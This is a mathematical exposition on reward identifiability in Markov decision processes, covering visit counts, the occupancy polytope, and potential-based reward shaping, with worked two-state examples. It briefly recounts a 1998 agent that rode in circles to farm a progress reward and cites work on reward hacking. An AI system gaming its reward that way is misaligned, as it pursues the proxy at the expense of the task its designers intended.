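# What the Returns of All Policies Reveal About a Reward Function

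## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its behaviour according to numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. In textbook problems, the environment and the reward function are usually fixed, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

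The reverse question is how much of a reward function someone can reconstruct if they know exactly how the environment responds to every action and know the expected return of every policy. They can reconstruct most of it, but not all of it unless the environment has only one state. Elementary linear algebra shows exactly how much remains undetermined.

### A two-state environment

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities T, a start distribution μ0, a reward function R and a discount γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that this chance does not depend on anything earlier in the history. The start distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. The discount is a number strictly between 0 and 1,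 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use an environment small enough to work through by hand, with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action a always leads to state a, from either state. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

A reward function for this environment is a list of four numbers, always in the order (state 0, action 0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). One of the paper's own examples is R = (0, 3, 2, 1). Staying in room 0 pays nothing, moving from 0 to 1 pays 3, moving back pays 2 and staying in room 1 pays 1. (In general a reward may also depend on the state where the agent lands. Only its average over the possible next states affects expected returns, so one number R(s,a) per state and action is enough for now.)

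A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The deterministic policy πij takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1. There are four of these, but a policy can also randomise, for instance by taking action 1 in state 0 with probability 0.3, so "every policy" covers infinitely many.

One run of a policy produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states, actions and rewards. Under π10, the agent alternates between the rooms. If it starts in state 0, it earns rewards of 3, 2, 3, 2, …, and the trajectory's return is the discounted sum 3 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 2/8 + … = 16/3. If it starts in state 1, the return is 14/3. The return of the policy, J(π), is the average of these returns over the start distribution, which is 5 here.

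The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s. Q(s,a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes action a first, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy from then on. Each determines the other:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy takes in s

These are the Bellman equations, and they let us find these values without summing infinite series. For π11, which always chooses room 1, V(1) = 1 + 0.5 × V(1), so V(1) = 2. Then V(0) = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and J is 3.

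| Policy | V(0) | V(1) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| π01 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| π10 | 16/3 | 14/3 | 5 |
| π11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The advantage of an action is Q minus V, or how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. If an agent following π11 moves from state 1 to state 0 once and then returns to π11, it gets Q(1,0) = 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Since V(1) = 2, the advantage of that move is 2. Under π11, staying in state 0 has an advantage of −2. So π11 makes the right choice in state 0 and the wrong one in state 1. π10 corrects that mistake and has the highest return in the table.

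The returns alone do not determine R, because the reward (−1, 0, 5, 2) produces the same four returns, 1, 1, 5 and 3. For π11, staying in room 1 now gives a reward of 2 per step, so V(1) = 4, V(0) = 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the average is 3 as before. Randomised policies do not separate the two rewards either. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step gets an average reward of 1.5 per step under both, so its return is 3 in each case. The two rewards still differ in which step they reward most, which is the move from 0 to 1 under R and the move back under the new reward, where moving from 0 to 1 gives nothing. Rewards like these, which give every policy the same return in a given environment, are called indistinguishable in that environment.

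### Why the question arises

Writing down a reward function that captures a real task is hard, so reward learning tries to infer one from data, such as expert demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) or human judgements about which of two trajectories is better. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data.

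*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. The true reward R* produces the data f(R*). A reasonable learning algorithm with unlimited data ends up at some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), and the data give no basis for choosing one such R′ over another. Reward functions that yield the same data therefore form a class, and the algorithm can at best find the class that contains R*. If that class has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable. The size of the class depends on the data source and the environment, so a better algorithm cannot shrink it without extra assumptions.

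Partial identifiability is often harmless. Someone who wants the learned reward only to compute a best policy needs only that every reward in the class has the same best policies. In the two-room environment, π10 is best under both (0, 3, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 5, 2), so either reward works for computing a best policy, at least as long as the environment stays the same.

For the question about returns, f(R) is the complete record of J(π), one number for each policy. No experimenter could collect this record, because there are infinitely many policies and each would need a great many runs to estimate its average return accurately. But it is useful as an ideal limit. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that anything computable from f(R) leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as f(R) does. Both the ranking of policies from best to worst and the set of optimal policies are computable from J, so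 perfect data about either leaves open everything that the full set of returns leaves open, and possibly more.

A similar ambiguity recurs in research on inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a potential, an arbitrary number attached to each state, however rich the data. Much of this work assumes an expert who chooses better actions more often but not always. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such an expert's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the long-run values of the actions. A change in the reward that raises all those values by the same amount in a given state therefore does not change the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result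 from finite environments to much more general state and action spaces, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the ambiguity also arises in games with several players.

Returns reveal somewhat more about a reward function than behaviour does. Adding 1 to every reward in the two-room environment doesn't change how such an expert acts, but it raises every return by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so anyone who knows the returns could detect the change.

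### The proof behind the count, and its assumptions

The count of free variables that returns leave in R comes from one step in a longer proof. The 2022 paper is mainly about proxy rewards, the imperfect stand-ins that designers optimise in place of what they really want. For the proof, Skalse and colleagues needed to know how many dimensions the policies' visit counts occupy. A visit count is the discounted number of times a policy uses a given action in a given state. To find this, they asked what the value of J for every policy would reveal about R, and answered in one short paragraph that it leaves at least |S| − 1 free variables. (|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.) This lower bound was enough for their purpose. Showing that there are no more free variables takes a separate argument, though *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the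 same figure, |S| − 1, as the dimension of the set of rewards that share one J.

For the 2022 results, Skalse and colleagues assume that S and A are finite, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward for each transition has a finite mean. Because S and A are finite, a reward function is a finite list of numbers that can be counted. A state is reachable if some policy visits it with positive probability from the start distribution. The rewards of an unreachable state would never enter any return, so they could not be inferred from the returns. The finite-mean assumption allows for random rewards, which affect an expected return only through their means. Requiring two actions excludes the case of a single policy with nothing to compare it to, although the count also holds in that case.

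The paper's definition of an MDP permits a discount factor of γ = 0 or γ = 1, but the count requires 0 < γ < 1. At γ = 1, the infinite sums can diverge. At γ = 0, only the first step has any weight, so rewards in states where the agent cannot start do not affect any return.

### Equations, unknowns and free variables

Each known return gives an equation in the unknown rewards. Under π01 the agent stays in its starting room forever, and one unit of reward per step is worth 2 in total. Each room is the starting point half the time, so the return is R(0,0) + R(1,1), which equals 1 according to the table. For π10 the same reasoning gives R(0,1) + R(1,0) = 5. These equations are linear, meaning that the unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. Every policy yields a linear equation, so the question is how much these equations can determine about the rewards.

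A smaller system shows the general rule. Take three unknowns and two equations:

x + y = 5

y + z = 3

A vector is a list of numbers that can be added to another list of the same length or multiplied by a number, entry by entry. The coefficients of the first equation form the vector (1, 1, 0), and those of the second form (0, 1, 1). The span of these two vectors is everything that scaling and adding them can produce, which here is a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. A set of vectors is linearly independent if none of them lies in the span of the rest. These two are linearly independent because neither is a multiple of the other.

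The variable y can take any value t, and then x = 5 − t and z = 3 − t. Adding the equation x + 2y + z = 8 does not narrow these solutions, because it is the sum of the first two equations and its coefficient vector (1, 2, 1) lies in the span of theirs. Adding z = 1 instead leaves the single solution x = 3, y = 2, z = 1, because its coefficient vector (0, 0, 1) lies outside that span.

What counts, then, is the number of linearly independent equations, known as the rank of the system. As long as the equations do not contradict one another,

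free variables = unknowns − rank.

For the original pair, that is 3 − 2 = 1. Adding the redundant third equation leaves the rank at 2, so the result is still 1. Adding z = 1 instead raises the rank to 3, which leaves no freedom.

In the original pair, all three unknowns vary together, so "free variable" is a slightly misleading name, because it suggests that one particular unknown is loose while the others are fixed. The equations leave a direction of change free. Adding (−t, t, −t) to a solution changes neither x + y nor y + z, and the set of all changes that preserve both sums is the kernel of the system. The kernel always contains the zero vector, since adding zero leaves both sums the same. The solutions form a copy of the kernel shifted to pass through one known solution, such as (5, 0, 3). This copy is a line that misses the origin, since x = y = z = 0 satisfies neither equation. Such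 a set is called an affine subspace, which is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue that need not pass through the origin.

### The answer in advance

The reward function has |S||A| unknowns, one for each state-action pair. The policies supply infinitely many equations, but only |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 of them are linearly independent, which leaves |S| − 1 free variables.

In the two-room environment that means four unknowns, three independent equations and one free variable. The rewards compatible with the returns in the table are exactly those of the form (0, 3, 2, 1) + t × (−1, −3, 3, 1), which form a line in four-dimensional space. Setting t = 1 gives the second reward above, (−1, 0, 5, 2). With ten states and four actions there are 40 unknowns, 31 independent equations and nine free variables. The free directions come from potential shaping, a way of changing rewards that uses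 one number per state, so the number of free variables doesn't depend on the number of actions. A new action adds |S| unknown rewards, but the returns of the new policies it allows add exactly |S| independent equations.

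## A policy's return as a weighted sum of rewards

Following the agent by hand in the two-state environment turned the returns of π01 and π10 into the equations R(0,0) + R(1,1) = 1 and R(0,1) + R(1,0) = 5. Every policy in every finite environment gives an equation of this kind, and its coefficients depend on how often the policy uses each action in each state.

From here on, the environment in the example stays the same, but the true reward is R = (1, 0, 0, 2). The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 0, 2 for staying in state 1, and 0 for moving between the states.

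### Visit counts

Write Sₜ and Aₜ for the state and action at step t, starting from t = 0. The visit count of a state-action pair under a policy π is

F(π)[s,a] = P(S₀ = s, A₀ = a) + γ P(S₁ = s, A₁ = a) + γ² P(S₂ = s, A₂ = a) + …

Using the pair at the first step adds 1 to the count, using it at the next step adds γ, and so on, with each use weighted by its probability. F(π) without brackets is the whole vector, with one entry per state-action pair. Researchers often call it the occupancy measure.

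The discounted count F(π)[s,a] is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s if each run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. This is because a run then reaches step t with probability γᵗ. With γ = 0.5, this is like tossing a coin after each step to decide whether to continue.

The policy π00 always chooses action 0. If the agent starts in state 0, it uses the pair (0,0) at every step, for a count of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If it starts in state 1, it uses (1,0) once, for a count of 1, and then (0,0) at every later step, for a count of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Each start has probability 0.5, so the expected count is 1.5 for (0,0) and 0.5 for (1,0), and F(π00) = (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0). By symmetry, F(π11) = (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5).

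The earlier calculation gives a count of 1 for both (0,0) and (1,1) under π01. Under π10, the agent alternates between the two states. If it starts in state 0, it uses (0,1) at steps 0, 2, 4, …, for a count of 4/3, and (1,0) at the steps in between, for a count of 2/3. Starting in state 1 swaps these counts, so each pair's count averages to 1 over the two starting states.

None of these calculations used the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that occupancy measures split the calculation of J into two steps, one that does not involve the reward and one that is linear in it. Someone who knows the environment's dynamics can therefore calculate F(π) for any policy without knowing the reward.

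Some papers scale the counts differently. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply every count by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. F(π00) then becomes (0.75, 0, 0.25, 0). Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, use the same scaling and interpret the result as a probability. If a step t is chosen at random with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the scaled count is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step. The unscaled counts are more convenient here because they multiply the rewards directly.

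### From counts to returns

A policy's return is its expected discounted sum of rewards. Below, Σₜ is a sum over all steps and Σₛₐ is a sum over all state-action pairs.

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(Sₜ,Aₜ) ]

= Σₜ γᵗ E[ R(Sₜ,Aₜ) ]

= Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) R(s,a)

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) F(π)[s,a]

The second line exchanges the sum and the expectation, which discounting justifies even though the sum has infinitely many terms. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the absolute values of all the terms add up to at most M/(1 − γ), so the order of adding and averaging does not matter. The third line writes out the expected reward at step t, and the fourth groups the terms that contain the same R(s,a). The coefficient of R(s,a) is then the visit count.

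The final sum multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This is their dot product, so the result in short is J(π) = F(π)·R. For the four deterministic policies it gives:

| Policy | F(π) | J(π) for R = (1, 0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| π01 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| π10 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| π11 | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | 3 |

The Bellman equations give the same returns.

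For someone who knows the returns but not the rewards, the counts are known coefficients and the entries of R are unknowns. The table becomes four linear equations:

1.5 R(0,0) + 0.5 R(1,0) = 1.5

R(0,0) + R(1,1) = 3

R(0,1) + R(1,0) = 0

0.5 R(0,1) + 1.5 R(1,1) = 3

Suppose that R′ is another reward, and let D = R′ − R. Replacing R with R′ changes the return of π by F(π)·R′ − F(π)·R = F(π)·D. So R and R′ are indistinguishable exactly when F(π)·D = 0 for every policy π. Two vectors whose dot product is zero are called orthogonal. In two or three dimensions, this means that they meet at a right angle or that at least one of them is zero.

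The vector (−1, −3, 3, 1) passes this test. Its dot product with F(π00) is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, and the other three rows of the table also give zero. Adding it to R = (1, 0, 0, 2) gives (0, −3, 3, 3), which has the same four returns. The two indistinguishable rewards in the earlier example also differed by this vector, although the true reward there was different. The test depends only on D and the visit counts, so the reward changes that leave every return the same do not depend on the true reward.

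### Two constraints on the counts

At each step the agent uses exactly one state-action pair, so the probabilities of the pairs at that step add up to 1. The visit counts in F(π) therefore add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), as Skalse and colleagues note in the 2022 proof. In the example, the total is 2 for every policy.

The other constraint applies to each state separately. An agent can be in a state s′ because it started there, which has probability μ0(s′), or because an earlier action took it there. If it takes action a in state s at one step, it is in s′ at the next step with probability T(s′|s,a). The arrival comes one step later than the departure, so it counts γ times as much. Adding up over all steps gives

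Σₐ F(π)[s′,a] = μ0(s′) + γ Σₛₐ T(s′|s,a) F(π)[s,a]

for every state s′. The left side is the total count for s′, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this the discounted flow-conservation constraint. The name comes from networks of pipes, where whatever flows into a junction must also flow out.

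In the two-state environment, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1, so the two flow equations are

F[0,0] + F[0,1] = 0.5 + 0.5 × (F[0,0] + F[1,0])

F[1,0] + F[1,1] = 0.5 + 0.5 × (F[0,1] + F[1,1])

For π00, the equation for state 0 is 1.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2, and the equation for state 1 is 0.5 = 0.5 + 0. Adding the flow equations of all states gives total = 1 + γ × total, so the total is again 1/(1 − γ). The rule about the total therefore follows from the flow equations.

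The flow equations also explain where the undetectable change (−1, −3, 3, 1) comes from. Subtract the equation for state 1 from the equation for state 0 and move everything to the left side. The starting probabilities cancel, which leaves

0.5 F[0,0] + 1.5 F[0,1] − 1.5 F[1,0] − 0.5 F[1,1] = 0.

This holds for every policy, so the vector (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5) is orthogonal to every F(π). Multiplying it by −2 gives (−1, −3, 3, 1). Adding this vector to the rewards leaves every policy's return unchanged, because arrivals and departures balance under every policy.

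### The polytope of possible counts

Non-negative numbers x[s,a] are the visit counts of some policy exactly when they satisfy the flow equations. Such a policy takes action a in state s with probability x[s,a]/w(s), where w(s) is the sum of x[s,a] over the actions. If w(s) is zero, any action probabilities will do in that state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes this way of recovering a policy as well known.

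We still need to check that this policy has the counts x. Once the policy is fixed, the flow equations involve only the state totals, and both w and the policy's true totals satisfy them. Let d be the difference between the two. The starting probabilities cancel, so each d(s′) is γ times a sum of the values d(s), weighted by the chances of moving from s to s′. Taking absolute values and adding over s′ shows that the sum of |d(s)| over all states is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero.

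Different policies can share the same counts, but only if they never visit the states where they differ. If the agent always started in state 0, π00 and π01 would both have the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), because neither would reach state 1. With the uniform start, every policy visits both states, so every policy has its own vector.

Linear equations and inequalities define the set of possible visit counts, and the fixed total keeps it bounded. The set is therefore a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides that generalizes the polygon. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces this description, for problems without discounting, to a linear program that Manne published in 1960, and *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization* credits Derman (1970) with the polytope of state-action frequencies.

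The polytope in the example is small enough to draw. Let x = F[0,1] be the count of moves from state 0 to state 1, and let y = F[1,0] be the count of moves back. The flow equations determine the other two entries:

F = (1 − 2x + y, x, y, 1 + x − 2y)

Each possible vector is therefore a point (x, y) in the plane. None of the four entries can be negative, and each of these four conditions bounds the region with a straight line. The region is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0) for π01, (0.5, 0) for π11, (1, 1) for π10 and (0, 0.5) for π00. Policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in one state, and policies at opposite corners choose different actions in both.

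Substituting R = (1, 0, 0, 2) into the formula for F gives J = 3 − 3y. The return depends only on how often the agent moves from state 1 to state 0, and it is highest along the side where y = 0, from π01 to π11. Every policy that never leaves state 1 is therefore optimal, whatever it does in state 0. In general, a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may also reach it at other points. Finding the best policy is a linear program, which Kim and colleagues state as maximising the dot product of reward and counts subject to the flow equations.

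### Why stochastic policies add no equations

The corners in the example belong to the deterministic policies, and this holds in general. A vector of counts has |S||A| entries, and it is a corner only if |S||A| independent constraints hold there with equality. The flow equations supply |S| of them. The remaining |S|(|A| − 1) must come from entries that are zero, so at most |S| entries are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one and the policy takes a single action there. If the policy leaves some states unvisited, the same count over the visited states gives the same result. Conversely, the vector of every deterministic policy is a corner, because it has zeros for all the actions the policy does not take, and with those zeros fixed the flow equations have only one solution.

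*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this count without discounting, where the rule that the frequencies add up to 1 replaces one redundant flow equation.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. For any policy π there are therefore deterministic policies π₁, π₂, … and non-negative weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1, with

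F(π) = λ₁ F(π₁) + λ₂ F(π₂) + …

Taking the dot product with R gives J(π) = λ₁ J(π₁) + λ₂ J(π₂) + …, with the same weights. Anyone who knows the returns of the deterministic policies can therefore compute the return of π, so the equation for J(π) puts no further constraint on R.

Consider a policy that always takes action 0 in state 0 and chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step in state 1. If an agent starts in state 1, each step halves the probability that it is still there, and discounting contributes another factor of 1/2, so the discounted count for state 1 is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Half of the runs start in state 1, so the average count over all runs is 2/3, split evenly between the two actions. The rest of the total of 2 goes to the pair (0,0), so the vector is (4/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3). This equals two thirds of F(π00) plus one third of F(π01), so the return is 2/3 × 1.5 +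 1/3 × 3 = 2.

The coin is fair, but the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 because an agent that tosses it at every step gets repeated chances to leave state 1. If the agent instead tossed it once at the start and followed π00 or π01 for the whole run, the weights would be 1/2 each. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, an agent that mixes the policies "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction once and sticks with it, while an agent that mixes the action probabilities chooses again at every step.

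A policy that tosses once has to remember the result, so its action probabilities depend on more than the current state. Policies with memory add no equations either. The derivation of the flow equations used only what happens after an action, not how the agent chose it, so the counts of these policies lie in the same polytope. The single toss gives the counts (1.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), the same as a memoryless policy that leaves state 1 with probability 1/3 at every step.

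All this assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization* shows that if the agent sees only part of the state, polynomial inequalities restrict the achievable counts to a portion of the polytope.

With full observation, infinitely many equations come down to at most |A| to the power |S|, one for each deterministic policy. For ten states and four actions that is still more than a million, of which only 31 are independent. The example already contains a redundant equation, because

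F(π10) = 2 F(π00) + 2 F(π11) − 3 F(π01).

The returns satisfy the same relation, since 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 3 = 0. The relation also explains why, as Skalse and colleagues found by computer, any reward in this environment that gives three of the four policies equal returns must give the fourth the same return. If π00, π11 and π01 all have return c, then π10 has return 2c + 2c − 3c = c, and the same holds when the relation is solved for any other policy.

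### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far one number R(s,a) has stood in for a reward R(s,a,s′) that may also depend on the state s′ where the agent lands. Skalse and Abate handle this case with a longer vector of counts that has one entry for each transition (s,a,s′). An agent that takes action a in state s lands in s′ with probability T(s′|s,a), so the count of the transition is F(π)[s,a] × T(s′|s,a). The return is again a weighted sum:

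J(π) = Σ over all transitions of F(π)[s,a] × T(s′|s,a) × R(s,a,s′)

Grouping the terms with the same s and a gives

J(π) = Σₛₐ F(π)[s,a] × (average of R(s,a,s′) over the possible next states).

A policy can change how often the agent takes action a in state s, but not the probability of each next state after that action. The rewards for the different next states therefore enter every policy's return in the same proportions, so the return depends on these rewards only through their average, weighted by those probabilities.

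Next-state redistribution is any change to R(s,a,s′) that keeps its average over next states, weighted by their probabilities, the same for every state and action. Skalse and colleagues introduced it as S′-redistribution in their 2023 paper on partial identifiability. It leaves every policy's return unchanged, and it adds free variables of its own only when rewards may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

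An example needs a random transition, so suppose that action 1 in state 0 now leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 and leaves the agent in state 0 with probability 0.25. The original reward for this action is 0 wherever the agent lands. Another reward function gives −1 when the move succeeds and 3 when it fails. Its average for this action is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, so it gives every policy the same return as the original, even though it rewards the agent for failing. Single runs still differ, since an agent whose first move fails receives 3 instead of 0, but these differences cancel in the average over runs.

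Redistribution also includes changing the rewards of transitions that never happen. In the original environment, action 1 never leaves the agent in state 0. The reward for that transition could be a million or minus a million without changing any return.

Skalse and Abate stress that replacing R(s,a,s′) by its average is safe only for one set of transition probabilities. If the move from state 0 failed half the time instead of a quarter, the reward that gives −1 for success and 3 for failure would average 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 for that action, while the original reward would still average 0.

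## Potential shaping: reward changes that leave every return the same

The flow equations gave one reward change, (−1, −3, 3, 1), that leaves every return in the two-state environment the same. A more direct method constructs such changes in any environment, starting from one number per state.

### The two forms of shaping

A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state. Any assignment will do, and Φ need not have anything to do with the true reward. Potential shaping uses it to change the reward of every transition:

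R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γ times the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. When rewards have one number per state-action pair, the term for the next state becomes an average:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average of Φ over the possible next states) − Φ(s)

The two forms have the same effect on returns because returns depend only on this average. A designer can use the transition form without knowing the transition probabilities, because the form does not contain them.

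In the two-state environment every action has a certain outcome, so the two forms coincide. Let Φ be c in state 0 and −c in state 1. With γ = 0.5, the four changes are

(0,0): 0.5c − c = −0.5c

(0,1): −0.5c − c = −1.5c

(1,0): 0.5c + c = 1.5c

(1,1): −0.5c + c = 0.5c

Setting c = 2 gives (−1, −3, 3, 1). To see what the change does to the returns for any c, take its dot product with the visit counts of the four deterministic policies:

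| Policy | F(π) | Change in J(π) |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | −0.75c + 0.75c = 0 |
| π01 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.5c + 0.5c = 0 |
| π10 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1.5c + 1.5c = 0 |
| π11 | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | −0.75c + 0.75c = 0 |

Every other policy's counts are a weighted average of these four vectors, so no policy's return changes. For instance, with c = 1, the reward (1, 0, 0, 2) becomes (0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5), and the four returns are still 1.5, 3, 0 and 3.

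### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first T steps, shaping adds this to the discounted sum of rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. A sum that collapses like this is a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

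γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γᵀ shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore adds exactly −Φ(s₀) to the return of an infinite trajectory, whatever the agent does after the start.

Suppose Φ = (1, −1) and an agent starts in state 0. If it stays there, it gets an extra −0.5 at every step, for a discounted sum of −0.5 × 2 = −1. If it alternates between the states, the extra rewards are −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, …, and their discounted sum is again −1.5 + 0.75 − 0.375 + … = −1.

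A policy has no influence on where the agent starts. Averaging over the start distribution gives

J′(π) = J(π) − Σₛ μ0(s)Φ(s)

and the last term is the same for every policy. If the average of Φ over the start distribution is zero, all returns stay exactly as they were. If it isn't, every return moves by the same amount, and only the differences between policies survive. The potential (1, 0) has an average of 0.5 under the uniform start. It changes the reward by (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0), and the returns of the four policies drop from 1.5, 3, 0 and 3 to 1, 2.5, −0.5 and 2.5.

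The flow equations give the same result without following any trajectory. Suppose we multiply the equation for each state s′ by Φ(s′) and add the equations up. The left side becomes the total potential of the states the agent leaves, weighted by visit counts. The right side becomes the average starting potential plus γ times the total potential of the states it enters. Therefore, γ times the total for states entered, minus the total for states left, equals minus the average starting potential for every vector of counts that satisfies the equations.

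The result also has a short proof from the Bellman equations, which MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) sets as an exercise. Let V and V′ be a policy's value functions under the original and shaped rewards. The Bellman equation for V′ contains −Φ(s) from the shaping term. Adding Φ(s) to both sides shows that V′ + Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the original reward. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

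Shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s), so even when Φ averages zero, it changes the expected return from particular starting states. Under R = (1, 0, 0, 2), the values of π01 are 2 in state 0 and 4 in state 1. Shaping with Φ = (1, −1) changes them to 1 and 5, and the average remains 3. Q(s,a) also falls by Φ(s) for every action in s. The advantages Q − V therefore stay the same, so an expert whose choices depend only on these differences acts identically under any shaping, whether or not Φ averages zero.

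### How many different changes there are

Each state has its own potential, so there are |S| numbers to choose. The exact number of independent reward changes depends on whether two different potentials can produce the same change.

They can't when γ is below 1. If two potentials produced the same change, their difference would be a potential that produces no change at all. Call it Φ. It would satisfy

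γ × (average of Φ over the possible next states) = Φ(s)

for every state s and every action. Consider a state where the absolute value of Φ is largest, and call that value m. An average of potentials is at most m in absolute value, so the left side is at most γm, while the right side has absolute value m. This gives m ≤ γm, which forces m = 0. So Φ is zero everywhere, and the two potentials were the same after all. At γ = 1 the argument fails, because any constant potential satisfies the equation.

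The reward changes that come from shaping therefore form a space with |S| dimensions, one for each state. Keeping the returns fixed requires Σₛ μ0(s)Φ(s) = 0. This is one linear equation, and some potentials violate it (for example, Φ = 1 in every state, for which the sum is 1), so it removes exactly one dimension and leaves |S| − 1.

With two states and a uniform start, the condition makes Φ(1) = −Φ(0), and the family is the line already found. A different start distribution gives a different line. If the agent always started in state 0, the condition would be Φ(0) = 0, and the potential (0, c) would change the reward by (0, 0.5c, −c, −0.5c). For positive c, the agent gains 0.5c when it moves to state 1, then loses 0.5c for every step it stays there and c when it moves back. Discounted to the moment of arrival, these losses total c whether the agent leaves immediately, later or never. The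 one-step delay between the gain and the arrival halves this total to 0.5c, which cancels the gain.

Shaping thus accounts for |S| − 1 free variables in the reward. We can prove separately, by counting the independent visit-count vectors, that every other change to a state-action reward alters at least one policy's return.

The missing dimension has a simple interpretation. Adding a constant c to every reward is itself a case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, because

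γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c

The average of this potential is −c/(1 − γ), so every return rises by c/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a reward of c at every step. Every potential is the sum of its average and a potential with average zero, so every shaping is an invisible change plus a constant reward. For example, the potential (1, 0) is 0.5 plus (0.5, −0.5). The second part changes the reward by (−0.25, −0.75, 0.75, 0.25), and the constant part subtracts 0.25 from every entry, which gives the change of (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 0) found above. To shape a reward without changing the returns, one can choose any Φ and then add (1 − γ) times its average to every reward.

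### Where shaping came from

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). An agent rewarded only for finishing a task may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, but these can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites this case as the motivation for the 1999 result. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. With a potential, a circular route earns no extra reward overall, because the agent loses as much by riding away from the goal as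 it gained by riding towards it.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* concerns reward changes that preserve the optimal policies, a weaker requirement than preserving every return. It also proves a converse, described in the abstract, that any transformation other than potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. The exception is multiplying the reward by a positive number, which is always safe. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem shows only that no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all dynamics, so other changes can still be safe in particular environments.

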